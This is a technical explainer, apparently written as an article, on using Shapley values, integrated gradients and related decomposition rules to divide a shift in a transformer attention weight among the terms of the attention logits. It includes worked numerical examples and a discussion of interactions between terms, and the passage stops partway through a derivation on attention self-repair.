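# Shapley values for changes in attention: dividing a shift among the terms of the attention logits

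## Attention logits, attention weights and Shapley values

A transformer, the type of neural network behind current language models, processes text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words). Its attention heads carry information from one token position to another. For each position, a head computes attention weights over the positions it can read. These weights sum to 1 and determine how much the head takes from each of those positions. The head computes the weights from scores called attention logits, and each logit is a sum of many contributions from earlier parts of the network. When a weight differs between two prompts, or between two versions of a model, several of those contributions have usually changed, so the problem is to determine how much of the difference to attribute to each.

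Lloyd Shapley introduced the Shapley value in 1953, in cooperative game theory, as a rule for sharing a joint payoff among players who contribute unequally. Machine-learning researchers later used it to divide a model's prediction among its input features. For attention, the players are the contributions to the logits and the payoff is the change in one attention weight. Integrated gradients, a method from 2017, divides the same change by a different rule.

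### From the residual stream to the attention weight

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the layers of a transformer as communicating through a residual stream. At each token position, the stream is a vector, the sum of the token's embedding (its initial vector) and the outputs of all layers so far. A head applies three learned matrices to these vectors. The first turns the vector at the current position into a query $q$, and the other two turn the vector at each position $j$ the head can read into a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$. The query and keys determine how much each value contributes to the head's output.

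The formula for the weights goes back to Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*. With $d_k$ for the number of entries in a query or key, the attention logit of key $j$ and its attention weight are

$$z_j=\frac{q\cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d_k}},\qquad a_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_l e^{z_l}}.$$

The second expression is the softmax, and the head's output is the sum of the values, each multiplied by its weight. Dividing by $\sqrt{d_k}$ keeps the logits moderate. The dot product of two random vectors whose entries have variance 1 has variance $d_k$, and Vaswani and colleagues suspected that large products push the softmax into regions where its gradients almost vanish. In models that predict the next token, a mask sets the logits of later positions to minus infinity, so those positions get no weight.

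The softmax makes each key's attention weight depend on the logits of all the keys. Three keys with logits 2, 1 and 0 receive weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. If the first logit rises to 3, the weights become about 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the second and third keys lose attention even though their own logits have not changed.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) uses "attention score" for the quantity before the softmax, while *Scaling Attention Head Analysis via Gradient-Based Attribution in Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026) uses it for the weight after the softmax. The term "attention logit" avoids this ambiguity, as long as it isn't confused with the output logit, the score a model gives to a candidate for the next token.

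### Why the logits are a sum of terms

Suppose for the moment that the head reads the residual stream directly. The stream vector at the query position is a sum of component outputs $o_i$, and the vector at key position $j$ is a sum of outputs $p_l^{(j)}$. Matrix multiplication and the dot product both distribute over sums, so

$$z_j=\frac{1}{\sqrt{d_k}}\sum_i\sum_l (W_Q o_i)\cdot(W_K p_l^{(j)}),$$

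where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ are the query and key matrices. Twelve components on each side give 144 products. An analyst can keep them all separate or group them, for instance by query-side component with the keys left whole.

In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) split each component's output along directions taken from the head's combined query-key matrix, then compute what each piece contributes to the logit of every key. These contributions add up exactly to the row of logits. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* instead splits the head's weights into subcomponents and writes the logit as a sum over pairs of them. A logit term is any such additive part, written as a vector with one entry for each key position.

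Many real models complicate this by applying layer normalisation whenever a head reads from the stream. Layer normalisation subtracts the mean of the vector's entries, divides by a measure of their spread, multiplies by learned weights and adds a learned bias. As Elhage and colleagues point out, every step except the division is a fixed affine map (a linear map plus a constant), which one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The division can't be folded in this way because the divisor depends on the whole vector, and so on every component at once.

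For example, if two components write the same vector $u$ and the stream contains nothing else, the stream holds $2u$ and each component supplies half of the head's input. If one component is removed and the model recomputes the divisor, the divisor also halves and the head's input is unchanged. If the divisor is frozen, the same removal halves the input. Additivity therefore holds only while the scale stays fixed, and the terms describe the head's arithmetic at that scale, which can differ from what happens when someone removes a component from the running model. Freezing the divisor is common practice. *DifFRACT* (2026), a circuit-tracing method for diffusion models, freezes both the normalisation denominators and the attention weights, so it traces what passes through attention but does not explain why the weights took the values they did.

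Comparing two states involves two scales. The usual method would compute each state's terms with that state's own divisors, which makes both sums exact. But a component's term can then change even if the component writes the same vector in both states, because other components have changed the divisor. One could also list the change of scale as a separate contribution, which would divide the same total differently.

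### The attention shift, and why a term covers every key

Fix one query position and one key position of interest, the target $t$. Write $z^0$ for the row of logits in the baseline state and $z^1$ for the row in the final state. The attention shift is

$$\Delta=a_t(z^1)-a_t(z^0).$$

The baseline may be another prompt, an earlier model, or an artificial state in which all logits are zero and each of $n$ keys has weight $1/n$. The credits explain how attention changes between two texts if the baseline is another prompt, or how the head's attention differs from uniform if the baseline is zero logits. Comparing two prompts also requires corresponding key positions, so that each entry in one row can be compared with an entry in the other.

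It would be simpler to record only a term's entry at the target key. That fails because of a basic property of the softmax. Add the same number $b$ to every logit:

$$\frac{e^{z_t+b}}{\sum_l e^{z_l+b}}=\frac{e^b e^{z_t}}{e^b\sum_l e^{z_l}}=a_t.$$

Adding the same constant $b$ to every key's logit leaves the attention weights unchanged, because the factor $e^b$ cancels in the softmax. Suppose one term adds 3 to every key's logit and another adds 1 to the target's logit alone. The second term causes the whole shift in attention, even though the first supplies three quarters of the increase in the target's logit.

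The slope of the softmax makes the same point for small changes. If a term changes the logits by a small vector $\delta$, the target's weight changes by approximately

$$a_t\Big(\delta_t-\sum_j a_j\delta_j\Big).$$

A term's effect on the target's attention weight depends on its entry at the target minus its average entry over all keys, with each key weighted by the attention it already has. A term can therefore raise the target's weight without changing the target's logit, by lowering the logit of a competing key that has a lot of attention. Franco and colleagues build on this by treating a contribution as important to the extent that it raises the target's logit relative to those of competing keys.

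Biases supply an example from real architectures. *LIG* (2026), which applies integrated gradients to the flow of information within a layer, writes queries and keys with learned bias vectors $b_Q$ and $b_K$. When one multiplies out the dot product, the key bias appears only in $(W_Q x)\cdot b_K$ and $b_Q\cdot b_K$, where $x$ is the stream vector at the query position. Neither product depends on the key position, so the key bias can add a large amount to every logit and never change an attention weight. (Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, breaks this: the rotated bias then differs from key to key.)

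### Sequential replacement and the Shapley value

Let there be $m$ terms, and let $\delta_i$ be the vector by which term $i$ changes between baseline and final state. For any coalition $S$, a set of terms switched to their final values while the others keep their baseline values, define the payoff

$$v(S)=a_t\Big(z^0+\sum_{i\in S}\delta_i\Big)-a_t(z^0).$$

The empty coalition has payoff zero and the full one has payoff $\Delta$.

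The most direct way to divide $\Delta$ is sequential replacement, which switches the terms one at a time and credits each with the change it causes. Mei and Lin (2026), in *Attributing Differences Between Forecast Runs to Input Changes*, describe this method for banks' loss forecasts, where it is called walk analysis and where portfolios, economic scenarios and models all change between runs. The same algebra applies with the attention weight in place of the forecast. Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the intermediate values cancel and the credits add up to $\Delta$ exactly in any order. However, the individual credits generally depend on the order, because the softmax is not linear and a term's effect varies with which terms have already been switched.

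The Shapley value removes that dependence by averaging a term's credit over all $m!$ orders. Grouping the orders by the coalition that comes before term $i$ gives the usual formula:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big].$$

The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With three terms, a term's effect has weight 1/3 when the term comes first, 1/3 when it comes last, and 1/6 when it comes after each of the other two terms alone.

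Four properties characterise this rule, and each has a concrete meaning for attention.

- The credits sum to the attention shift. Game theorists call this efficiency.
- Terms with equal effects in every coalition get equal credit. Two terms qualify if their changes $\delta_i$ are the same vector, or differ only by a constant added to every key.
- A term that changes no coalition's payoff gets zero. A change that is equal for all keys is such a case.
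- Credits add across games. A term's credit for the combined weight of two keys is the sum of its credits for each. Since all the weights of a query sum to 1 in every coalition, a term's credits over all the keys must sum to zero: what it gives to some positions it takes from others.

No other rule has all four, but this uniqueness holds only for a game that has already been set up. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, compared several ways of turning a prediction into a game and found that they can give very different credits, which in their view makes the appeal to uniqueness meaningless. The payoff above corresponds to what they call Baseline Shapley, in which an absent feature takes its baseline value. They favour it because it gives zero credit to features the model does not use, whereas the version based on conditional expectations can give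 such features credit. With Baseline Shapley, the analyst must still choose the baseline and the list of players, and there are many possible lists for attention logits.

Mei and Lin require every coalition, meaning a mixture of old and new inputs, to be one that the forecasting system can run and that makes economic sense. A softmax accepts any row of numbers, so attention always meets the first requirement. The second is harder to meet, because a row that combines half the terms of one prompt with half the terms of another may not match any text the model could receive.

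### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed a division that needs no orders. All inputs move together in a straight line from baseline to final value, and each input collects its local effect along the way. For logit terms, let $a(\alpha)$ be the attention weights at $z^0+\alpha(z^1-z^0)$, with $\alpha$ running from 0 to 1. The credit of term $i$ is then

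$$\mathrm{IG}_i=\int_0^1 a_t(\alpha)\Big(\delta_{i,t}-\sum_j a_j(\alpha)\,\delta_{i,j}\Big)\,d\alpha.$$

The integrand is the small-change formula from above, evaluated at each point of the path. These credits also sum to $\Delta$, and a change that is equal for all keys again gets zero credit.

Integrated gradients corresponds to the Aumann-Shapley value, a cost-sharing rule from economics. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks with a Polynomial Time Algorithm for Shapley Values* (2019) describes that value as the extension of Shapley's to games with infinitely many players, each of negligible weight. The ordinary Shapley value adds each term's change all at once, whereas integrated gradients adds it gradually. If we cut every term's change into a thousand equal slices and add all the slices in random order, about the same fraction of each term's change will usually be in place at any point,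 so the logits stay close to the straight line.

Integrated gradients and the Shapley value agree when the payoff is linear in the terms, so they nearly agree for small shifts. Otherwise they can differ. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of $\min(x_1,x_2)$, with a baseline of zero for both inputs and final values of 1 and 3. On the straight path $x_1$ is always the smaller, so integrated gradients credits it with the entire increase. The Shapley value gives each input one half, because the function rises only when the second input changes, and each input comes second in one of the two orders. They call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective", which seems right because the function alone does not determine which division is correct.

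### Attention as the thing explained

Much of the work connecting Shapley values to attention has a different aim, which is to explain the model's output using attention weights. In the best-known result, Ethayarajh and Jurafsky (2021, *Attention Flows are Shapley Value Explanations*) proved that attention weights are not Shapley values unless every player receives the same attention. Shapley values must add up to the payoff, so the payoff would have to be the sum of the attention weights. A token that attends to others gives out weights that sum to 1, so it adds exactly 1 to any coalition it joins. Its Shapley value is therefore 1, however much attention it receives. Input embeddings attend to nothing, so their Shapley value would be 0, yet some of them receive attention.

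Ethayarajh and Jurafsky also showed that attention flows are Shapley values for players within a single layer. These flows come from treating the attention weights as pipe capacities and computing the maximum flow through the network. *Attention Flows for General Transformers* (Metzger, Siber and colleagues, 2022) extends the construction to models with a decoder, the part that generates text. *Integrating Attention into Explanation Frameworks for Language and Vision Transformers* (Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke, 2025) makes the tokens players and builds the payoff from attention weights multiplied by gradients of the output. None of this bears on whether one can divide a change in an attention weight among logit terms, because the weight is then the payoff, while the 2021 proof concerns weights as credits.

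No study published by October 2026 appears to compute exact Shapley values of an attention weight over individual logit terms. The closest method is ACC++, by Franco and colleagues, which ranks terms by integrated gradients on a single attention weight. *Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) also works with a head's queries, keys and values, but it scores components by how closely they align with directions that separate two contrasting answers. Its scores therefore describe a component's part in the task rather than a change in an attention weight. The interactive display in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* lets a reader inspect coalitions by hand, by choosing pairs of subcomponents and seeing the attention logits they produce together, but it does not average over the coalitions.

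The amount of computation probably explains part of the gap. An exact calculation needs the payoff of all $2^m$ coalitions. For bank forecasts, each payoff requires a full run of the system. For attention, it requires only a vector sum and a softmax once the terms are known. With two terms, the whole calculation fits on a few lines, while ten terms need 1,024 evaluations and twenty need about a million. Fine-grained decompositions are far larger. For example, splitting fifty upstream components along 64 directions gives 3,200 terms, so one must sample orders, group terms or use integrated gradients instead.

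## A worked example: two logit terms and two orders

Suppose one query can read two keys, a target and a competitor. In the baseline state the target's attention logit is −4 and the competitor's is 0. Two terms then change: term A adds 3 to the target's logit and term B adds 2, which brings it to 1. The competitor's logit stays at 0. With two keys the softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so the target's weight is the logistic function of its own logit $z$:

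$$a=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},\qquad \frac{da}{dz}=a(1-a).$$

| Terms at their final value | Target's logit | Target's weight | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | −4 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| A only | −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 |
| B only | −2 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| A and B | 1 | 0.731 | 0.197 |

The attention shift to divide is 0.731 − 0.018 = 0.713.

### The two orders

If A changes first, the weight goes from 0.018 to 0.269 and then to 0.731, so A gets 0.251 and B gets 0.462. If B changes first, B gets 0.101 and A gets 0.612. A's share of the shift is 35% if it changes first and 86% if it changes second. When A changes first, B looks like the main cause even though it is the smaller term.

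The difference arises because the slope of the softmax varies with the logit. The curve is almost flat near a logit of −4 and steepest at 0, where its slope is 0.25. Whichever term changes first makes much of its change where the curve is flat, and the other then moves the logit through the steep part. B adds 0.051 to the weight per unit of logit when it changes first, moving the logit from −4 to −2, but 0.231 per unit when it changes second, moving the logit from −1 to 1.

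On their own, A and B raise the weight by 0.251 and 0.101, or 0.352 together. The remaining 0.361, about half the shift, is the interaction, which appears only when both terms have changed. Sequential replacement gives all of it to the later term. The Shapley value averages the two orders, so each term gets half of the interaction, for a total of 0.431 for A and 0.282 for B. Removing one term at a time from the final state gives effects of 0.612 for A and 0.462 for B. These sum to 1.074 because each includes the whole interaction.

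Economists have faced the same problem in logistic regression. Fairlie (2006), in *An Extension of the Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition Technique to Logit and Probit Models*, divided a gap of 30 percentage points in home-computer ownership between white and Black Americans among income, education, family structure and other characteristics. He gave one group the other's values, one variable at a time. When he reversed the order, the credit for family characteristics fell from 2.89 to 1.75 points, the credits for education and income rose slightly, and the total stayed the same. He attributed such effects to the starting point on the logistic curve and to how far the other variables move along it. His gap ran from about 43% to 73%, where the curve's slope stays between 0.20 and 0.25. In the attention example the slope ranges from 0.018 to 0.25, so order matters far more. When the results vary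 substantially with order, he suggested randomising it over many simulations, which approximates the Shapley average. By 2017, nearly a thousand studies had used the technique, according to Fairlie's *Addressing Path Dependence and Incorporating Sample Weights in the Nonlinear Blinder-Oaxaca Decomposition*.

A straight-line approximation doesn't depend on order, but its estimate of the total can be far off. In an earlier study of people leaving self-employment, Fairlie found that differences in assets explained 11% of a racial gap under the logistic model and 114% under a linear one. In the attention example, multiplying each term's change by the baseline slope accounts for 12% of the shift, while multiplying by the final slope accounts for 138%.

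Some methods for transformers use one fixed order. *TPA* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) detects hallucinations, meaning answers that the retrieved documents do not support, by dividing the probability of each generated token among parts of the model. It computes a provisional probability from the residual stream after every block and assigns the change to that block. These shares also depend on the order, but the layers run in that order, which is a reason to choose it. The terms of an attention logit have no comparable order, because the head computes their sum in a single dot product, even if the terms come from different layers.

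Heads within one attention block also run in parallel, and Lu and colleagues divide the block's credit among them in proportion to the exponential of each head's contribution to the token's output logit. The same rule would give A 0.521 and B 0.192. Because exponentials are always positive, even a head that lowers the output logit gets a share with the same sign as the block's total.

### Where Shapley and integrated gradients part

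Integrated gradients gives A 0.428 and B 0.285. The straight path raises both terms together, so the slope is the same for both at every point, and their credits keep the 3 to 2 ratio of their changes. Sundararajan and Najmi call this property proportionality. If a function depends only on the sum of its inputs and the baseline is zero, the credits are proportional to the inputs. Here the inputs are the changes in the two terms, which are zero at baseline.

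The Shapley value is close to this result, but the closeness comes from the chosen numbers. In its two orders, A covers the logits from −4 to −1 and from −2 to 1, so it covers the stretch from −2 to −1 twice. B never covers that stretch. Each term therefore gets half the shift, and then A gains and B loses half of the rise over the middle stretch:

$$\phi_A=\tfrac12(0.713+0.150),\qquad \phi_B=\tfrac12(0.713-0.150).$$

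The middle stretch has a slope of 0.150, and the average slope over the whole path is 0.143, so the two methods nearly agree. If the logit instead rises from −2.5 to 2.5, the middle stretch lies on the steepest part of the curve, and A gets 0.547 from the Shapley value but 0.509 from integrated gradients. The Shapley value can also give the smaller input more than integrated gradients does. For $(x_1+x_2)^3$, with final values $x_1=5$ and $x_2=1$, Sundararajan and Najmi report 170 and 46 from the Shapley value, against 180 and 36 from integrated gradients.

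They find the integrated-gradients result for the cube somewhat more principled. Opposing terms are a reason to prefer the Shapley value. Suppose the target's logit starts at 0, A raises it by 4 and B lowers it by 4. The weight stays at 0.5 along the whole straight path, where the slope is 0.25, so integrated gradients credits A with +1 and B with −1. But A alone would raise the weight by only 0.48, which is also its Shapley value. If A's change grows from 4 to 10, its integrated-gradients credit falls to 0.83, while its Shapley value rises to 0.74.

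Sundararajan and Najmi call this property demand monotonicity. If a function never decreases in an input, increasing that input should not reduce its credit. They show that Baseline Shapley is the only method that combines demand monotonicity with linearity, symmetry, zero credit for unused inputs and invariance to the units of measurement. If proportionality replaces demand monotonicity, integrated gradients is the only such method, so choosing between the two methods is partly a choice between these two properties.

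### Weight or log-odds

The order does not matter if the quantity to explain is the log-odds of the target's weight, $\log\frac{a}{1-a}$. With two keys and a competitor at 0, this equals the target's logit. It rises from −4 to 1, and A gets 3 and B gets 2 in every order. The Shapley value and integrated gradients give the same two numbers. *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* (2026) proves a similar result for naive Bayes, a classifier in which each variable's evidence adds to the log-odds. The Shapley values there equal the log-odds contributions, apart from an offset that is the same for every individual.

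With more keys, the target's log-odds are

$$\log\frac{a_t}{1-a_t}=z_t-\log\sum_{j\ne t}e^{z_j}.$$

A term that changes every competitor's logit by the same amount $c$ gets $\delta_t-c$ in any order, where $\delta_t$ is its change at the target. Additivity can fail once two or more terms move the competitors unequally. Let $p_j$ be competitor $j$'s share of the attention that the competitors hold at baseline. The interaction between A and B in log-odds is then

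$$-\log\frac{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_{A,j}+\delta_{B,j}}}{\left(\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_{A,j}}\right)\left(\sum_j p_j\,e^{\delta_{B,j}}\right)},$$

with all sums over the competitors. It is zero if either term treats the competitors alike. Take three keys with logits of 0, and let A lower one competitor by 3 and B lower the other by 3. The log-odds rise by 3 in total, but whichever term changes first gets 0.64 and the other gets 2.36. After the first change the untouched competitor still holds half of the attention, so the target gains little until that competitor falls as well.

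The log-ratio between two keys stays additive however many keys there are, because $\log(a_t/a_j)=z_t-z_j$. *Explaining a probabilistic prediction on the simplex with Shapley compositions* (2024) uses log-ratios to extend Shapley values to classifiers with more than two classes, so that the features' contributions add up in a space of whole distributions. For attention, one option is to use each logit minus the plain average of all the logits as the coordinates. A term's credit at each key is then its change at that key minus its average change over all keys, whatever order the terms are changed in. The disadvantage is that the plain average weights all keys equally, so a key with a millionth of the attention counts as much as a key with half of it.

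Several works on model outputs favour log-odds or logits:

- *Theoretical Evaluation of Asymmetric Shapley Values for Root-Cause Analysis* (2023) recommends explaining logits where possible, on the ground that probabilities are not additive.
- *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models Be Trusted?* (2026) computes Shapley values on log-odds for models whose top probability often exceeds 0.95, where further evidence barely moves the probability. The method clips probabilities at 0.0001 to keep the log-odds finite. Clipping ten times higher or lower hardly changed the ranking of features.
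- *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) traces logits partly because the gradient through the final softmax vanishes when the model is confident.

The empirical results are more mixed. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tests whether attribution methods find planted triggers. Methods that integrate along a path did better on logits, methods based on class-activation maps did better on probabilities, and the performance of gradient methods fluctuated.

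Unlike a final prediction, an attention weight is multiplied by a value vector, so the weight is better than log-odds for explaining what the head passes on. A rise in weight from 0.0001 to 0.01 is a change of 4.6 in log-odds, almost as large as the change of 5 in the worked example, but it adds less than 0.01 to the share the head takes from that position, compared with 0.713 in the example. Log-odds are better for measuring the effect of each term, even when the weight is too close to 0 or 1 to change much.

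The weight also suits averages over many prompts. Because Shapley credits add across games, averaging a term's credits gives its credit for the change in average attention, whereas the average of the log-odds generally differs from the log-odds of the average weight. Shanbhag, Ghosh and Rubin (2021), in *Unified Shapley Framework to Explain Prediction Drift*, divide changes between two samples of predictions, with a measure of change that depends on the use case. In one of their examples, three features take the same values in both samples but in different combinations, and the predictions change from 3, 8 and 15 to 9, 8 and 6. Average attention could likewise shift between two sets of prompts even if each term had the same distribution of values in both.

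### Splitting a term

An analyst could list A as two terms of 1.5 each, for example because two components supply it. This changes neither the logits nor B. There are now three players, and B comes first, in the middle or last equally often. Its effect is 0.101 when it comes first, 0.302 after one half of A and 0.462 after both. B's Shapley value is the average of these, 0.288, up from 0.282 before the split. The halves of A get 0.212 each, so A's total falls from 0.431 to 0.425.

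Integrated gradients still gives B 0.285 and the two halves of A 0.428 together, since each piece's credit is proportional to its size.

If A is split into ever finer pieces while B stays whole, B's Shapley value rises towards 0.297, past the integrated-gradients figure, so splitting one term does not in itself make the two methods agree. They agree exactly when both terms are split into pieces of equal size. With three pieces of 1 for A and two for B, there are five interchangeable players, and each gets a fifth of the shift.

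The difference of 0.006 is small, but it comes only from splitting A into halves. One remedy is the Owen value, which Mei and Lin describe for bank forecasts. It averages only over orders that keep the members of a group together. With the halves of A in one group, B again gets 0.282. The result then depends on the grouping, and Mei and Lin advise fixing the groups before looking at any results.

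### Walk analysis, LMDI and Shapley values

*Attributing Forecast Gaps to Component Models in Complex Model Suites* (Mei and Lin, 2026) compares three ways of explaining why predicted loan losses differ from actual ones. Expected loss is the exposure times the probability of default times the share lost on default, so the components interact much as logit terms do.

Mei and Lin introduce walk analysis with a simpler product, sales as price times volume. A model predicts a price of \$2 and a volume of 16, but the actual figures are \$1 and 10, which leaves a gap of \$22 in sales. Replacing the predicted price first assigns \$16 to price and \$6 to volume. Replacing the volume first assigns \$10 to price and \$12 to volume. Because this walk starts from the larger sales figure and works down, the \$6 interaction goes to whichever component changes first, whereas in the attention example it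 goes to the later one. They recommend the Shapley value over any single walk.

The logarithmic mean Divisia index (LMDI) needs no orders. It takes logarithms to turn the product into a sum, then rescales the parts so that they add up to the original gap. *The LMDI approach to decomposition analysis* (2005), a practical guide for energy studies, cites an earlier comparison that found it the preferred method in its field. Applied to attention, it starts from

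$$\log a_t=z_t-\log Z,\qquad Z=\sum_j e^{z_j},$$

where $Z$ is the normaliser of the softmax. The logarithm of the weight rises by 3.705: A contributes 3, B contributes 2 and the growth of $Z$ takes away 1.295. The scale factor is the shift divided by the change in the logarithm, 0.713 / 3.705 = 0.192.

| Method | A | B | Normaliser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk, A first | 0.251 | 0.462 | |
| Walk, B first | 0.612 | 0.101 | |
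| Shapley value | 0.431 | 0.282 | |
| Integrated gradients | 0.428 | 0.285 | |
| LMDI | 0.577 | 0.385 | −0.249 |

LMDI credits the two terms with more than the whole shift and offsets the excess with a negative credit for the normaliser. That makes sense for loans, where default rates and loss rates come from separate models that an analyst can replace independently. A softmax's normaliser is not a separate component, and here it grew only because A and B raised the target's logit. A term that added 3 to every key's logit would change no attention weight, yet LMDI would credit it with 0.577 and reduce the normaliser's credit by the same amount.

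In this example, applying the same rescaling to the log-odds removes the problem. The log-odds rise by 5, so the factor is 0.713 / 5, and A and B get 0.428 and 0.285, the same as under integrated gradients. This rescaling fails too when there are several competitors and the terms change their logits by different amounts, because the log-odds no longer split into fixed parts.

### Computing cost and sampling error

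An exact Shapley calculation for $n$ terms covers $2^n$ coalitions, which is more than a billion for thirty terms. Each coalition's attention weight is used in the Shapley values of several terms, so a program should store it. A single evaluation can be fast even for loans. With the component forecasts stored, one evaluation of 40,000 loans over 24 months took Mei and Lin at most one to two seconds.

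Grouping twenty terms into five groups of four lets an Owen calculation use at most 1,152 coalitions instead of about a million, according to the bound in Mei and Lin's paper on forecast runs. The Owen calculation uses a different division rule, so its results are not the ordinary Shapley values.

Sampling random orders estimates the ordinary Shapley value. With $N$ orders, the standard error of a term's credit is its standard deviation across orders divided by $\sqrt N$. In the example, A's credit is 0.251 or 0.612 with equal probability, a standard deviation of 0.18. A hundred random orders would leave an error of about 0.018, and reducing it to 0.001 would take about 33,000. Sampling is unnecessary with only two orders, but for larger sets of terms with interactions this strong, sampling gives errors of the same size. The credits from each order sum to the shift, so the estimated credits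 do too at any sample size, and a correct total is no evidence that the individual credits are accurate.

Mei and Lin recommend sampling each order together with its reverse, so that a term that comes early in one comes late in the other. When A is split into halves, a hundred independent orders give B's credit a standard error of 0.015. Fifty orders and their reverses take the same amount of computation and reduce the standard error to 0.0013.

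Integrated gradients requires only the slopes at points along the path, and the number of points does not grow with the number of terms. Using the midpoints of ten equal steps gives an estimated total shift of 0.714, compared with the actual 0.713.

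## Redundant terms and jointly needed terms

In the worked example, about half of the attention shift came from interaction between the two terms, and the Shapley value split that interaction equally between them. The credits alone are not enough to determine the size of an interaction, or even its sign. Two constructed heads with identical terms and similar credits show how much information can be lost this way.

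Both heads have two keys, a target and a competitor. The competitor's logit is 0, and two terms each add 6 to the target's logit. The target's log-odds start at −2 in the redundant head and at −8 in the joint head.

| | Redundant head | Joint head |
|---|---|---|
| Weight at baseline | 0.119 | 0.0003 |
| Weight with one term | 0.982 | 0.119 |
| Weight with both terms | 0.99995 | 0.982 |
| Attention shift | 0.881 | 0.982 |
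| Credit per term, Shapley value or integrated gradients | 0.440 | 0.491 |
| Cost of removing one term from the final state | 0.018 | 0.863 |

In the redundant head, either term alone raises the weight from 0.119 to 0.982, and adding the other raises it by only another 0.018. In the joint head, one term alone raises the weight only to 0.119, and both together raise it to 0.982. Yet the Shapley value and integrated gradients both split the shift equally between the two terms in each head, as must any rule that treats equal terms equally and distributes the whole shift.

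Log-odds don't distinguish the two heads either. Each term gets a Shapley value of 6 in both heads, with no interaction, because the heads differ only in where the terms start on the softmax curve. Redundancy in this sense depends on the baseline, so the same head's terms could be redundant on one prompt and jointly needed on another.

### Adding a term and removing a term

Averaging the two orders hides the difference between adding a term to the baseline and removing it from the final state. In the redundant head, the effect is 0.863 when the term is added and 0.018 when it is removed. In the joint head, these effects are 0.119 and 0.863. Removing one term therefore loses 2% of the shift in the redundant head and 88% in the joint head, rather than the half one would predict from the credit of 0.440.

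Removing terms one at a time can also mislead. In the redundant head, removing either term alone barely reduces the shift, so an analyst who drops every such term will drop both and lose the whole shift.

In *Attribution Patching*, Nanda draws a similar distinction for activation patching, which copies an internal quantity from one run of a model into another and measures the change in the output. Copying from a run with the right answer into a run with the wrong one tests whether the quantity is sufficient. He considers showing sufficiency much stronger evidence than showing that the quantity matters. In the redundant head, each term is close to sufficient and neither is necessary. The joint head requires both terms, so each would get only 12% of the shift in the sufficiency test.

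### The pairwise interaction

The interaction of two terms is

$$I_{AB}=v(\{A,B\})-v(\{A\})-v(\{B\}).$$

The interaction is 0.881 − 0.863 − 0.863 = −0.845 in the redundant head and 0.982 − 0.119 − 0.119 = +0.744 in the joint head. A negative value means that the terms overlap, and a positive value means that each makes the other more effective. The interaction should be reported with the credits because together they recover the separate effects that were averaged. A term's credit minus half the interaction is the effect of adding it alone, and its credit plus half the interaction is the amount lost by removing it.

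With $m$ terms, a pair's interaction depends on which other terms are already in place, and the Shapley interaction index averages over those coalitions:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{S\not\ni i,j}\frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-2)!}{(m-1)!}\big[v(S\cup\{i,j\})-v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\cup\{j\})+v(S)\big].$$

According to *An interaction index for multichoice games* (2018), Grabisch extended the interaction index from pairs to larger groups in 1997, and the index of a single player equals its Shapley value. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* (2022) equivalently defines a pair's interaction as the credit the two players get when merged into one, minus the credit each would get if the other were absent.

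This average gives each coalition size the same total weight, so interactions of opposite sign can cancel. For example, with four terms of 4 each and a baseline of −8, the interaction of any two terms is +0.464 when neither of the others is present, 0 when one is and −0.464 when both are. The index is therefore zero, although the two terms are jointly needed when the others are absent and redundant when both are present. *Game-Theoretic Understanding of Misclassification* also reports interactions separately by the number of other players present, which would reveal the cancellation.

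Signs are harder to interpret for groups of three. *A Coopetition Index for Coalitions in Simple Games* (2024) warns that the index for triplets switches between positive and negative as the number of members who must act together grows. In attention, too, the sign of a three-way interaction doesn't reliably separate redundant terms from jointly needed ones. Three terms that each add 6 to the logit have a three-way interaction of +0.827 from a baseline of −2, where any one is enough, and +0.625 from a baseline of −14, where all three are necessary. The pairwise indices still differ in sign, at −0.431 in the first case and +0.431 in the second.

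If an exact Shapley calculation has stored every coalition's payoff, the interactions require no further evaluations. Otherwise, the number of evaluations depends on the number of pairs, which is 435 for thirty terms and about 5.1 million for 3,200. Measuring each pair only at the baseline takes 466 softmax evaluations for thirty terms, but in the four-term example it would find only the positive interaction. An analyst could also restrict the table to terms with large credits, but if many redundant terms share one effect, each one's credit may fall below the cut-off.

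The calculation takes much more compute when the payoff is the model's output, because each evaluation then requires running the model. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) leaves interactions between components out of its correction for gradient estimates, since the number of computations would grow with the square of the number of components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form about 524,000 pairs.

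### Saturation and attention self-repair

Redundancy can also arise between keys if the payoff is the model's output instead of an attention weight. Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, call this attention self-repair. Suppose two keys have weights of 0.5 and carry the same value, 1, while a third has a weight near 0 and a value of 0. Lowering the first key's logit until it loses its attention shifts that attention to the second key through the softmax, and the head's output stays at 1. The output falls only if both logits fall. The first key's attention weight changes by 0.5, so a division of the attention shift would include a change that doesn't appear in the output.

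Gradients miss the effect too. Let $y$ be the model's output and $g_k$ the slope of $y$ with respect to the attention weight $a_k$. The slope of $y$ with respect to the attention logit $z_j$ is then

$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial z_j}=a_j\sum_{k\ne j}a_k\,(g_j-g_k).$$

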